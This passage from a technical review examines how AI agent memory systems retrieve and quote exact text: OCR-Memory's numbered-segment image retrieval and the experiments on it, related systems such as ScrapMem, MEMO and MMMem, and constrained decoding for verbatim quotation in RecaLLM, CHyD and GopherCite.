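Even a citation that supports the answer doesn't prove that the model used the cited passage. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B decides whether to add a citation to a simple factual answer. They ran each question with a relevant document and with an irrelevant one, then swapped parts of the model's internal activity between the two runs. The decision depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in both the document and the question. The model could therefore answer from its training and cite a document that happened to agree. Llama-3.1-8B is a small model and wrote its own citation marks, so the result may not apply to Claude.

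More recent tools can quote an article accurately and still misjudge what it discusses. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) gave three tools 102 articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern. For each article, the tool had to supply a quotation and judge whether the plume was discussed in substance or only in passing. A script checked the quotations. All 100 from OpenAI's Codex and all 101 from Claude Code were exact, although both tools can run programs on files and may have copied the text that way instead of generating it. Google's NotebookLM, which answers only from documents that the user uploads, changed the wording in 7 of 101. All three tools recognized the 18 articles that discussed the plume in substance. But of the 84 that mentioned it only in passing, Codex wrongly classed 66 as substantial,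 NotebookLM 65 and Claude Code 34.

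## OCR-Memory: choosing numbered segments and fetching their text

Anthropic's Citations feature can't search a history too long for the context window. OCR-Memory, which Li and colleagues presented in April 2026, searches the history as images, which take up fewer tokens than the same text. A small model marks the segments in the images that are relevant to the question, and a program copies the text of those segments from a log into the prompt of the main agent, which carries out the task. Li and colleagues trained the small model only to find evidence, not to answer questions, and used GPT-4 as the main agent in most of their experiments.

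### Storing the history twice

The system divides the agent's history into chunks and keeps each chunk in two forms. One is the exact text of every segment, in a log. The other is an image of the same text, with a red box around each segment and the segment's number in large white figures on a red background. Li and colleagues write the memory bank as

*M* = {*m*₁, …, *m*_N}, where *m*ᵢ = (*I*ᵢ, {*s*(*i*, 1), …, *s*(*i*, *K*ᵢ)}, πᵢ).

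Here *I*ᵢ is the image of chunk *i*, *s*(*i*, *k*) is the stored text of its segment *k*, and *K*ᵢ is the number of segments on the image. The last item, πᵢ, holds details such as the time and the task. Segment numbering restarts at 1 on every image, so a full index consists of the image number and the segment number.

The six segments of the train log would fit on one image. The cancellation notice would be (1, 6), and if the conversation continued on a second image, the first message there would be (2, 1). Where the history is cut matters because the model labels each image separately, but Li and colleagues don't specify where to cut it or how many segments go on an image.

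The numbered boxes come from a technique for photographs. In *Set-of-Mark Prompting Unleashes Extraordinary Visual Grounding in GPT-4V*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) worked with an OpenAI model that could describe a picture well but could hardly give the coordinates of an object in it. They used segmentation software to divide a picture into regions and printed a number on each one. The model could then answer that the lamp was number 12, and a program could look up that region. This works because the model can read a printed number in the picture and repeat it in an answer. Numbering the sentences of a document helps for the same reason.

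OCR-Memory doesn't need segmentation software, because the program that draws the page already has each segment's position. In the Set-of-Mark paper, Yang and colleagues advise against marks that resemble what is already in the picture, such as numbers on a page of arithmetic. Agent logs are full of numbers, so the labels have to stand out by their size and color. Yang and colleagues also found that GPT-4V was the only model they tried that could use the marks without training. OCR-Memory uses a much smaller model built mainly to transcribe documents, so Li and colleagues had to train it for the task.

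### From a question to a set of segments

That model is DeepSeek-OCR, whose encoder cuts an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and compresses them sixteenfold into vision tokens. According to Wei and colleagues, an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has 4,096 patches and becomes 256 tokens. The language model that processes these tokens uses only about 570 million of its three billion parameters for each token, which keeps it fairly fast.

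In OCR-Memory, the language model receives an image's vision tokens along with the question. It outputs one label *y*(*i*, *k*) for each segment, 1 if the segment is relevant and 0 if it isn't. The system blocks every other token at these positions, which is a very simple form of constrained decoding. For the train log, the ideal output for a question about the current booking would be 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1. A program collects the segments labeled 1 from all the images:

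*S*(*q*) = {(*i*, *k*) : *y*(*i*, *k*) = 1}.

Fetch then copies their texts from the log:

*E* = Fetch(*S*(*q*), *M*) = the texts *s*(*i*, *k*) for all (*i*, *k*) in *S*(*q*), joined together.

The method amounts to choosing indices, but the model never has to write one. This removes an error that Mallick and colleagues had to handle in their question-answering system, where the model sometimes generated numbers that belonged to no sentence. The model must still match each label to the correct box, because a label in the wrong position would select the neighboring segment.

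The label alone doesn't show how close the decision was. Before a language model chooses a token, it gives each candidate a raw score called a logit. Let *z*₁ be the logit for "1" and *z*₀ the logit for "0" at a segment's position. Li and colleagues turn the two into a relevance probability:

*p* = exp(*z*₁) / (exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₀)).

*p* depends only on the difference between the logits. If they are equal, *p* is 0.5. If the logit for "1" is 0.2 below the logit for "0", *p* is 1 / (1 + exp(0.2)), or about 0.45. Greedy decoding, which always takes the more likely token, would output 0 and drop that segment. OCR-Memory instead keeps every segment whose *p* is at least 0.4.

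Suppose the traveler asks which reference to show on board, and the model produces the following scores, which are invented for the example:

| Segment | Content | *z*₁ − *z*₀ | *p* | Greedy label | Reaches 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks for the 07:40 to Leeds | −2.0 | 0.12 | 0 | No |
| 2 | Searches trains | −3.0 | 0.05 | 0 | No |
| 3 | Booked, reference QX7-19B | 0.8 | 0.69 | 1 | Yes |
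| 4 | Confirms | −1.5 | 0.18 | 0 | No |
| 5 | Asks for a receipt | −2.5 | 0.08 | 0 | No |
| 6 | Cancelled and rebooked, reference QX7-91B | −0.2 | 0.45 | 0 | Yes |

The model gives the highest score to segment 3, which looks most like an ordinary booking. Greedy decoding would return only that segment, and the traveler would get an exact copy of the reference for the cancelled train. With the threshold, the program returns segments 3 and 6, and the main agent can tell that segment 6 replaces segment 3. The formula for *E* joins only the segments' texts, without the times stored in πᵢ, so the agent may have to work out the order of events from the wording. That is easy here because segment 6 mentions the cancellation, but it would be harder with two successive tool results that each gave only a reference.

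The model can use the cancellation in segment 6 when it labels segment 3 only if both segments are on the same image. If the cancellation were at the top of the next image, the model would label segment 3 without it. Marking segment 3 as relevant would then be correct, since nothing on its image indicates that the booking has changed.

### How many segments the agent receives

Li and colleagues would rather retrieve too much than miss something, so besides the low threshold, they have a rule that brings in the five highest-scoring segments. They cap retrieval at 20 segments per question, and when more qualify, the program keeps those with the highest probabilities.

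The paper gives two versions of the top-five rule. In the main text, the set selected from image *i* is

*S*ᵢ(*q*) = {(*i*, *k*) : *p*(*i*, *k*) ≥ τ} ∪ TopK,

where τ is the threshold and TopK contains the *K* segments with the highest probabilities on that image. The symbol ∪ means that the program takes everything in either set, so the best *K* segments of every image always come along. In the appendix, which gives the values τ = 0.4 and *K* = 5, the top five are a fallback that applies only if no segment reaches the threshold.

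For the traveler's question, the appendix's version returns segments 3 and 6. The main text's version also returns 4, 1 and 5, the next three in order of probability, and leaves out only segment 2. Both versions return the one segment the traveler needs, so recall is 100%, but precision is 50% for the appendix's version and 20% for the main text's.

The difference is larger for a longer history. Under the main text's formula, four images with at least five segments each are enough to reach the cap of 20 segments, so retrieval would return exactly 20 for every question, however few were relevant. It is unclear from the appendix whether the fallback applies to each image or to the whole memory. If it applies to each image, every page without a relevant segment adds five irrelevant ones, and a long history would again reach the cap. If it applies to the whole memory, retrieval returns only two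 segments when only two are clearly relevant.

Under any of these readings, the retriever always returns something unless the memory is empty. If the traveler asks about a hotel that the log never mentions, all six probabilities might be below 0.1, and the agent would still receive five segments about trains. The copies would be exact, but the agent would have to notice that none of them answers the question. This results from the selection rule rather than from fetching by index. If a developer kept the threshold but removed the top-five rule, the retriever could return an empty set, though it would also miss more evidence when the model was unsure.

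### Training the model to judge relevance

Li and colleagues took their examples of questions paired with relevant and irrelevant passages from *HotpotQA*, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) paid crowd workers to write questions that require facts from two paragraphs and to mark the sentences that support each answer. One question asks which band a musician had been in before Mother Love Bone, and describes him as having died shortly before that band's album "Apple" was due out. The paragraph on Mother Love Bone identifies him as Andrew Wood, and a paragraph on the album *Return to Olympus* gives the answer by naming Wood as the singer of Malfunkshun.

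OCR-Memory uses a version of the dataset in which each question comes with the two paragraphs its author worked from and eight others, in random order. The HotpotQA researchers found the other eight by searching Wikipedia with the question, so these paragraphs tend to share words with it. They are useful for training because they keep a model from reliably finding the right paragraphs by matching words in the question. The training set has about 90,600 questions.

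Li and colleagues discarded the answers and drew the ten paragraphs as numbered boxes on an image. The correct output is 1 for each paragraph with a supporting sentence and 0 for the rest, so usually two 1s and eight 0s. They left the encoder unchanged to preserve its ability to recognize text. They trained the language model with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small set of corrections to them.

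Because irrelevant paragraphs outnumber relevant ones, a model could get most labels right by always answering 0. The training loss, which is the number that training tries to reduce, therefore counts missed evidence twice. For one image it is

*L* = −Σ [2 *y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)],

where the sum runs over the segments and *y* is the correct label. If the model gives a relevant paragraph a probability of 0.1, the loss increases by 2 × 2.30, or about 4.6. If it gives an irrelevant paragraph a probability of 0.9, which is an equally bad mistake in the other direction, the loss increases by only 2.3.

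The weighting also makes the model overstate the chance that a segment is relevant, even if it has learned its task perfectly. If a fraction *r* of the segments that look alike to the model are relevant, the loss is smallest when *p* / (1 − *p*) equals 2*r* / (1 − *r*). The model would therefore give 0.33 to a segment with a 20% chance of being relevant and 0.40 to one with a 25% chance. Li and colleagues call the scores "calibrated", which normally means that 40% of the segments scored 0.4 are relevant. With this loss, a threshold of 0.4 should instead let in segments with as little as a 25% chance of being relevant. That fits their preference for retrieving too much, but developers should take it into account when adjusting the threshold.

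An agent's log differs from these training pages in two ways that could matter. First, Wikipedia paragraphs in random order have no sequence of events, so the model gets little training in recognizing when a later segment replaces an earlier one, as segment 6 replaces segment 3. Second, every training page contains something relevant, whereas most pages of a long log contain nothing relevant to a given question. A model trained this way may therefore select segments from pages where it should select none. This is a guess based on the design of the training data, and it would have to be tested on real agent histories.

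### Shrinking old images and redrawing them

The model processes every image for every question, so image size largely determines how much computation a search takes. OCR-Memory follows a suggestion from Wei and colleagues to shrink older images. Images of the agent's five most recent steps stay at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels (256 vision tokens each), and older ones are reduced to 512 by 512 pixels (64 tokens each). To prepare the model for small images, Li and colleagues shrank a random 70% of the training pages in the same way.

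If each step took up one image, a history of 1,000 steps would need about 65,000 vision tokens per search, compared with 256,000 if every image stayed large. The model labels the images one at a time, so the history never has to fit in a single context window. In that sense, the system can consult histories of any length, as Li and colleagues say. But the work per question still grows in proportion to the number of images, and shrinking them only slows that growth.

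When the program selects a segment from a shrunken image, it redraws that image at full size from the text log. The image then stays large for the rest of the episode (the agent's current task). Since the program can always redraw an image, it doesn't have to store a large copy alongside the small one.

Redrawing a page helps with later questions, when the model can see the page clearly. It doesn't change the text the agent receives for the current question, because the program copies that text from the log. Suppose the train log is on an old, shrunken page, and the model selects segment 6 without being able to read the reference in it. The program copies the reference correctly and redraws the page. If the traveler then asks which seat went with the cancelled booking, the model can search a sharp image.

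The program redraws a blurred page only after the model has found something on it. This is a problem when a question depends on a small detail, such as which train had the reference QX7-19B. To select the right segment, the model would have to read those characters on the small image, where DeepSeek-OCR is least reliable. If it can't, the page stays blurred and the model misses the segment. A keyword search of the text log would find the reference immediately, so it would make sense to run one alongside the image search for questions like this.

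The more text an image contains, the larger it must be to stay legible. *ScrapMem* (Chang, 2026), which describes a system for storing personal histories on small devices, reports how many medical terms a system using DeepSeek-OCR could recover from page images of different sizes. It recovered 93% at 512 pixels, 86% at 256 pixels and 17% at 128 pixels. This suggests that OCR-Memory's smaller image size is still well above the size at which text becomes illegible. But Chang's pages averaged only 168 tokens as text, and denser pages would become illegible at larger sizes.

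Age is also a crude way to decide which pages to keep at high resolution. *Resolution as Attention for Efficient Agent Memory Perception* (2026) criticizes optical compression methods for using the same compression rate whether or not the content is relevant. This criticism applies only partly to OCR-Memory, which enlarges a page that has proved relevant. But it uses the larger image only from the next question on, so the first search of an important old page always uses the small one.

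The redrawing step also gives evidence about which version of the top-five rule the program used. If it took five segments from every image, as in the main text's formula, it would redraw every shrunken image at the first question, and shrinking them would save almost nothing. In one experiment, images averaged 82 tokens, much closer to 64 than to 256, so most must have stayed small. Either the program followed the appendix's version or it applied the cap of 20 before deciding which images to redraw.

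### Where the exact text comes from

The text log loses nothing, and the program could redraw all the images from it if they were deleted. Li and colleagues describe images as a "loss-free medium" for long-term memory, but shrinking a page destroys detail, and DeepSeek-OCR makes mistakes even on pages that a person could read. Without the log, the system would have to transcribe the selected boxes from the images and would again be guessing at blurred characters.

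ScrapMem has no such log. To save storage, it draws each day's emails, photographs and video stills on one page and permanently reduces the page's quality as it ages. In one schedule, pages more than two years old are shrunk to 60% of their original width and height and heavily compressed as JPEGs. This cut total storage from 924 to 300 megabytes. A graph of events helps the system find the right day, but as Chang points out, the graph can't restore a date or an identifier that has become illegible. With a similar schedule, the share of number questions it answered correctly fell from 57.2% to 55.3%. The drop is small on average, but a number that has blurred away can't be recovered because the system keeps no original. OCR-Memory avoids this by storing both the text and the images, so it uses more disk space than a text log alone.

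*AgentOCR* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also stores an agent's history as text and draws it as an image, but its agent works directly from the image. The agent doesn't select segments, and no program copies their text into the prompt, so an agent that needed the traveler's reference would have to read it off the image. At each step the agent chooses a compression factor *c*, and the program divides the height and width of the next image by the square root of *c*, so a factor of 2 halves the area. When the researchers fixed the factor at 2, the agent kept 87% of a text-based agent's performance on simulated household tasks but only 67% on tasks that involved searching for information. They attribute the larger loss to blurred text.

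A system can also lose the original wording before it renders any text as an image. *MMMem* (2026), a later study, compares several memory systems, including OCR-Memory and Mem-OCR. Mem-OCR takes the eight highest-ranked passages from the history, writes a new memory text from them and renders it as an image. Even a perfect reading of that image would recover only the new text, including any errors the model introduced when writing it.

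In OCR-Memory, the fetch step doesn't depend on the images. It needs only a list of valid indices, and it would return the same exact text whether the list came from a keyword search, a language model reading the numbered log as text, or a person. The images let the agent search a long history with fewer tokens. If the log is short enough to search as text, a developer could leave them out and the fetched text would still be an exact copy of what was stored.

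## What the OCR-Memory experiments show

### Faithfulness: 100% and 84.3%

Li and colleagues compared OCR-Memory, which fetches stored text, with a variant in which the retrieval model writes out the evidence. OCR-Memory scored 100% for retrieval faithfulness, and the variant scored 84.3%.

The 100% score follows from the design, since only a bug in the copying program could lower it. Li and colleagues point out that the score doesn't mean every selected segment is relevant.

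The measured 84.3% is hard to interpret because Li and colleagues don't report how many passages they tested, or whether they counted whole passages or the share of correct text within them. With 100 passages, sampling error alone would allow a true rate from about 77% to 91%. DeepSeek-OCR, the model they started from, reads clean text in large images with a precision of about 98%. At that precision, if word errors were independent, it would transcribe a 30-word passage perfectly a little over half the time. If 84.3% is the share of perfect passages, then either the passages were short or the variant was unusually accurate.

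The figure is also a poor guide to how often language models miscopy text, because this variant appears to read from images. Its errors would then include misread characters as well as miscopied ones. Models of this kind can also change legible words. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) altered about 5% of the characters on pages of web text and had 15 systems transcribe them. Scrambling letters inside words raised the word error rate of DeepSeek-OCR-2, a newer version of the model, by 2.5 percentage points on English pages, compared with under 0.2 points for two traditional OCR systems. A model that copies from text in its context window has no blurred letters to misread, so it would probably do better than 84.3% on ordinary passages.

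### Whether the retriever finds the right step

Li and colleagues tested relevance on part of Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on websites. For each task, the retriever searched records of earlier tasks on the same website domain. The researchers labeled the relevant steps from the full text logs. They call these labels "pseudo-gold", which usually means that the labels stand in for ones that people have checked, but they don't explain how they made them. They compared OCR-Memory with dense text retrieval, the standard form of similarity search:

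| Measure | Dense text retrieval | OCR-Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Recall@1 | 52.7% | 78.6% |
| Recall@5 | 74.3% | 93.4% |
| Recall@10 | 82.1% | 96.2% |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.61 | 0.84 |

Mean reciprocal rank measures how high the first relevant result appears. The score for each question is 1 divided by the position of that result, so it is 0.25 if the first relevant result is fourth. The table gives the average over all questions.

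Li and colleagues don't define Recall@k here. It could be the share of tasks with at least one relevant step among the first *k* results, in which case OCR-Memory's top result was wrong for about one task in five. It could also be the share of relevant steps found. A task with three relevant steps could then score at most one third at *k* = 1, so an average of 78.6% would require most tasks to have only one relevant step, and the two definitions would give similar figures.

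This is the strongest evidence that OCR-Memory chooses steps well. Similarity search has trouble telling apart steps from the same website because they often resemble each other. But the size of the advantage is uncertain, since Li and colleagues don't report the number of tasks or which model computed the vectors. If a language model produced the labels by judging each step against the task, the labels might also favor a retriever that works in a similar way.

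### Results on web and app tasks

The main experiments tested whether the agent did better with the retrieved text on two benchmarks, Mind2Web and AppWorld. At each step of a Mind2Web task, the agent chooses an element on a web page and acts on it. *Agent Workflow Memory* (2024) explains the four Mind2Web scores. Element accuracy measures whether the agent chose the right element, and action F1 measures whether it took the right action on it. The other two scores measure step success, which requires both the right element and the right action, and task success, which requires every step to succeed. In AppWorld, the agent operates simulated apps such as Spotify and Venmo.

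Li and colleagues gave each memory system a budget of 4,096 tokens and used GPT-4 as the agent. Besides an agent without memory and one with dense text retrieval, they tested three existing methods. MemoryBank stores text memories that fade unless the agent recalls them. The method from *Agent Workflow Memory* extracts reusable procedures from past tasks. *ACON* (2025) improves the instructions that a model follows when it compresses an agent's history. All scores are percentages:

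| Score | No memory | Dense text retrieval | MemoryBank | Reusable procedures | Improved compression | OCR-Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web element accuracy | 40.1 | 41.3 | 43.8 | 49.1 | 48.2 | 53.8 |
| Mind2Web action F1 | 46.2 | 48.2 | 49.5 | 55.7 | 54.1 | 59.2 |
| Mind2Web step success | 37.9 | 38.9 | 39.2 | 42.6 | 41.4 | 46.1 |
| Mind2Web task success | 2.2 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
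| AppWorld easy tasks | 68.7 | 72.5 | 81.3 | 84.1 | 84.8 | 86.2 |
| AppWorld medium tasks | 36.2 | 44.8 | 50.1 | 53.6 | 55.1 | 57.4 |
| AppWorld hard tasks | 20.9 | 21.4 | 24.9 | 27.2 | 28.7 | 30.8 |

OCR-Memory has the best score in every row, but its agent completed fewer than 5% of Mind2Web tasks without a mistake. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with the open model Qwen3-32B, OCR-Memory still outperformed dense text retrieval, with 48.6% element accuracy compared with 35.2%.

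OCR-Memory's lead over the best earlier methods is less certain. In its own GPT-4 tests on the same part of Mind2Web, *Agent Workflow Memory* reports 50.6% element accuracy, 45.1% step success and 4.8% task success, all higher than the scores Li and colleagues list for it. Against those figures, OCR-Memory's lead in step success shrinks from 3.5 points to 1.0, and the two methods tie on task success. The two sets of scores may differ because of the version of GPT-4 or the limit on memory.

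On AppWorld, Li and colleagues report average scores of 58.1% for OCR-Memory and 56.2% for the compression method, weighting the three difficulty levels equally. If they used the same test set as *ACON*, which has 57 easy, 48 medium and 63 hard tasks, OCR-Memory's lead is about three tasks out of 168, and one or two among the hard tasks. They describe the advantage as most pronounced on hard tasks. The relative improvement over dense text retrieval is largest on those tasks, but the gap in percentage points is smallest, at 9.4 points compared with 13.7 on easy tasks.

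Li and colleagues also didn't test an agent that simply keeps its full history. *ACON* did, using GPT-4.1. Without compression, the agent solved 56.0% of all tasks and 39.7% of the hard ones, while the best compressed version solved 30.2% of the hard ones. The longest input in a task averaged about 10,000 tokens, or 12,000 on hard tasks, which fits easily into the context windows of current models. Because the agents differ, 39.7% can't be compared directly with OCR-Memory's 30.8%. OCR-Memory can also draw on earlier tasks, and a full history that included them would be longer. Still, an agent that can keep everything may not need a retriever for tasks of this length.

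Dense text retrieval may also be a weak baseline on AppWorld. When *ACON* replaced the history with the past interactions most similar to the current query, the agent solved 27.4% of tasks. With the most recent interactions instead, it solved 45.8%.

### Pointing compared with writing

To find out what the numbered marks contribute, Li and colleagues removed them in two ways. One variant wrote out the relevant text, and the other predicted the coordinates of a box around it. They ran all three versions on Mind2Web:

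| How the model gives its selection | Element accuracy | Step success | Time per retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered marks | 53.8% | 46.1% | 1.7 seconds |
| Predicted box | 49.2% | 44.5% | 2.1 seconds |
| Generated text | 46.5% | 39.2% | 5.3 seconds |

Generating the stored text took about three times as long as selecting it by index, because the model had to produce every token. It also lowered the agent's element accuracy by 7.3 points. Li and colleagues attribute the lower scores to more frequent hallucination, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the loss came from altered wording. A model that generates the text may also choose worse passages, as Mallick and colleagues found in question answering, or return less text than a retriever that can select up to 20 segments.

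Comparing this table with the main results suggests that exact wording isn't the main reason for OCR-Memory's lead over dense text retrieval. The variant that generated its evidence reached 46.5% element accuracy, although the faithfulness test suggests that it often altered the text. Dense text retrieval, which returns stored text exactly, reached 41.3%. Step success was almost the same for both, at 39.2% and 38.9%. The variant apparently found more useful material, which made up for its copying errors.

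Another experiment varied only the size of the page images. Step success was 39.7% with every image at the small size and 46.5% with every image at the large size. OCR-Memory's mixture of sizes scored 46.1% while using an average of 82 vision tokens per image instead of 256. All three versions fetch their text from the log, so retrieval faithfulness would be 100% in each. The small images score more than six points lower because the model chooses worse segments when the pages are blurred.

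### Longer histories, token savings and costs

Li and colleagues tested longer records with a needle-in-a-haystack task, in which a system has to find one planted item in a long text. They turned the documents into images and measured how often the top result was the right one:

| Length of the text | Recall@1 | Compression ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 98.5% | 10.3 |
| 8,000 tokens | 97.2% | 10.2 |
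| 16,000 tokens | 95.8% | 10.7 |
| 32,000 tokens | 94.1% | 10.6 |

The retriever still found most needles at 32,000 tokens, using only about 3,000 vision tokens. But its error rate had roughly quadrupled, from 1.5% to 5.9%, and many agents now accumulate far longer histories. Li and colleagues don't report how a text-based retriever performed on this test, so we can't tell whether images helped or hurt the search. A planted item may also be easier to find than one of several similar bookings.

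The cost figures come from Mind2Web with continuous logging:

| Cost | Dense text retrieval | OCR-Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Text tokens given to the agent per step | 3,980 | 596 |
| Retrieval time per step | 0.3 seconds | 1.7 seconds |
| Disk space per episode | 18 KB | 1.47 MB |

OCR-Memory gives the agent less than a sixth as much text, but takes almost six times as long to retrieve it and needs about 80 times the disk space. A million episodes would take up about 1.5 terabytes instead of 18 gigabytes. The system also has to keep the retrieval model in memory alongside the main agent. Li and colleagues acknowledge these drawbacks and argue that space in the agent's context is the scarcer resource.

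The main agent reads fewer text tokens because the retriever passes on less text, not directly because history is stored as images. The agent never sees the images and receives only ordinary text. Dense text retrieval used almost its whole budget of 4,096 tokens. A developer could reduce that by retrieving fewer chunks, though this might miss more evidence. The 596-token figure also excludes the vision tokens that the retrieval model processes for each question.

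Li and colleagues also varied the memory budget from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens. OCR-Memory beat text retrieval on all four Mind2Web scores at every budget, and its lead was larger at smaller budgets. A selective retriever should have this advantage when space is short, whether it uses text or images.

### Which part of the system produces the gains

OCR-Memory differs from dense text retrieval in three ways, any of which could explain its better Recall@1. It uses a model that judges the segments together with the question and points to its choices. Li and colleagues trained that model to recognize relevant evidence, whereas they describe the retrieval baselines as needing no training. The model also reads images instead of text. The experiments don't separate the effects of these differences. Exact copying can't explain the better Recall@1, because it doesn't affect which segment ranks first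 and dense text retrieval also returns exact text.

The most useful missing baseline is a model that reads the numbered log as plain text and outputs indices. Li and colleagues could have used DeepSeek-OCR, since Wei and colleagues included 10% plain text in its training data, in sequences of 8,192 tokens. If a version trained on the same questions chose equally well from text, the images would be useful only for reducing the tokens needed to search. Training an ordinary vector search model on those questions would also help show how much of the gain comes from training.

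Locating passages by index can work well when the model searches plain text instead of images. In *MEMO*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to read a question and a set of text records, and to output the identifiers of relevant records and the positions of key passages in them. A program then copies the passages. With GPT-5.4-mini answering the questions and a 128-token memory limit, adding this step raised the average F1 score from 57.2 to 66.1 and cut memory use from 126 tokens to 70.

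This doesn't isolate the effect of pointing either, because Gao and colleagues trained the model on questions from the same four benchmarks they tested. The tight limit also makes any good selection valuable. Without a limit, GPT-5.4-mini scored 69.3 when given all the text, and the complete system, which can also present evidence as images, scored 69.8. In that setting, selection mainly saved tokens, using 84 instead of 254.

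Gao and colleagues also gave three answering models the available memory either as text or as a page image. With a 128-token limit, all three scored higher with text, by 3 to 20 points. Without a limit, two still scored 8 to 10 points higher with text, while GPT-5.4-mini scored 1 point higher with the image, which took 4,096 tokens. These results support OCR-Memory's decision to give the main agent text. They don't show that searching images is a mistake, because these models had to answer from the page, whereas OCR-Memory's retriever only has to select from it.

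### A later comparison with different results

In November 2026, *MMMem* included OCR-Memory among eight baselines for its own memory system. The tests used LoCoMo's long conversations, the image-and-text conversations of Mem-Gallery, and the long documents of LooGLE v2, with more than 1,100 questions from each. Two models answered the questions. The scores are F1 for the conversations and the official benchmark score for the documents:

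| Benchmark | Answering model | Dense text retrieval | OCR-Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | Qwen3.5-9B | 45.0 | 33.2 |
| LoCoMo | MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 43.4 | 30.7 |
| Mem-Gallery | Qwen3.5-9B | 55.8 | 23.2 |
| Mem-Gallery | MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 64.4 | 37.5 |
| LooGLE v2 | Qwen3.5-9B | 26.0 | 19.4 |
| LooGLE v2 | MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 22.0 | 17.8 |

Dense text retrieval outperformed OCR-Memory in all six comparisons, whereas Li and colleagues found the reverse on Mind2Web. With Qwen3.5-9B, OCR-Memory also did worse on every benchmark than giving the model up to 32,000 tokens of history.

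The reason is unclear because *MMMem* gives few details of how it ran OCR-Memory. It describes the baseline as selecting material from rendered pages, and the visual memory systems as providing history as such pages. It doesn't specify whether the researchers used the trained retriever or fetched the selected text from a log. If the answering models received page images, the comparison didn't test locate-then-transcribe retrieval. If they received the fetched text, then OCR-Memory's lead on web tasks doesn't extend to conversations and long documents.

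### What exact text adds to page images

In October 2026, Xia, Cheng and colleagues showed in *Found but Not Read* that answering from page images alone can be a serious handicap. They wrote questions about 1,173 documents and gave a model 16 retrieved page images for each question. The search found all the pages with evidence for 2,344 of the 2,346 questions, so almost every wrong answer came from the model failing to use a page it already had. They then asked the same questions with extracted text added to the images.

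When the evidence was on one page, Qwen3-VL-2B answered 35.0% of questions correctly from the images alone. Adding text from an OCR program raised this to 50.6%, and adding the exact text stored in the PDF raised it to 69.1%. When the answer required two pages, OCR text raised accuracy from 15.3% to 28.7%, and exact text raised it by about twice as much. All six models tested did better with exact text. In the Qwen3-VL family, larger models benefited less, but the eight-billion-parameter model still gained 23 points.

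The gap between OCR text and exact text gives some idea of how much accurate wording matters to the final answer. Both versions supplied 16 short blocks of text from the same pages. On average, the best OCR block contained only 76% of the words or word pieces in a passage of evidence. But the two versions also divided the pages into blocks differently, so wording may not explain the whole gap.

Much of the benefit came from separating the evidence from the rest of the page. When Xia and colleagues supplied the OCR blocks as separate image crops, without enlarging them or adding any text, the model gained 87% to 92% as much as it had from OCR text. Drawing red boxes around the same blocks on the full pages didn't help. OCR-Memory uses red boxes to give the retriever numbered choices, so this result isn't evidence against them. It then separates the selected text from the page before the main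 agent sees it, much as the crops did.

Text is a poor substitute for visual evidence. On another benchmark, adding extracted text raised accuracy by 8.5 points on questions about text but lowered it by 4.6 points on questions about charts and figures. In *Retrieved but Not Delivered*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit in memory for agents that handle images. With the retrieved items held fixed, giving an 8-billion-parameter model the original images raised its accuracy by 13.87 points, while perfect retrieval of the same messages added only 2.31. An agent's log can handle visual evidence by storing each original image under an index, because a program can fetch an image file unchanged just as it fetches text.

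The benefit of extracted text also depends on finding the right page. Xia and colleagues replaced the pages containing evidence with other pages, keeping the total at 16. The gain from OCR text fell from 14.9 points to 4.3 on one-page questions, and from 12.5 to 3.0 on two-page questions. The remaining gain came from other text in the same document, including some passages that repeated the answer. Text from an unrelated document made no measurable difference.

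## RecaLLM and CHyD: copying under a decoding constraint

A system can also let the model write the quotation itself and use constrained decoding to block every token that would depart from the source. Two systems do this. In *RecaLLM*, Whitecross and Rahimi (2026) trained small models to quote from their own context while reasoning. *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Signé, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) presents Constrained Hybrid Decoding (CHyD), which puts exact quotations into answers about technical documents.

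### Which tokens the model may write next

Let *c* be the source, as a sequence of tokens, and let *r*₁ … *r*ₖ be the tokens the model has copied so far. RecaLLM's set of allowed next tokens is

*A* = {*v* : *r*₁ … *r*ₖ occurs somewhere in *c* with *v* directly after it}.

Before each choice, a program sets the logits of all other tokens to minus infinity, which makes their probabilities zero. The only exception is the marker that ends the quotation, which the model may write at any point.

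Suppose a model is quoting the seat and reference from segment 3 of the train log, and "QX7-19B" consists of the tokens QX7, a hyphen, 19 and B:

| Copied so far | Where it occurs | Possible next tokens, besides stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | Any token in the log |
| seat | Segment 3 | 14 |
| seat 14 | Segment 3 | C |
| seat 14C, reference QX7- | Segment 3 | 19 |
| seat 14C, reference QX7-19 | Segment 3 | B |

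Once the model has written "seat", it can only continue the line or stop. If it starts at "reference", the copied text matches both segments 3 and 6 up to the hyphen, so the rule allows both 19 and 91. The model could therefore copy the old reference when the new booking's is needed, and the output would still be an exact quotation from the log.

The constraint prevents the garbled reference QX7-918. Suppose the model has written "QX7-91" and its next-step probabilities are 0.5 for "8", 0.3 for "B", 0.1 for stopping and 0.1 for everything else. The constraint blocks everything except "B" and stopping, which raises their probabilities to 0.75 and 0.25. The model therefore still has a one-in-four chance of producing the incomplete reference QX7-91. Stopping early can also cut a sentence off in a way that misleads.

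*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) used the technique before either system, in GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter DeepMind model that answered questions with quotations from web pages. After brief training, the model quoted perfectly about 75% of the time without the constraint. GopherCite combined free text with quotations enforced in this way, although Signé and colleagues write that they know of no earlier system that did.

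### Losing an entry while reasoning

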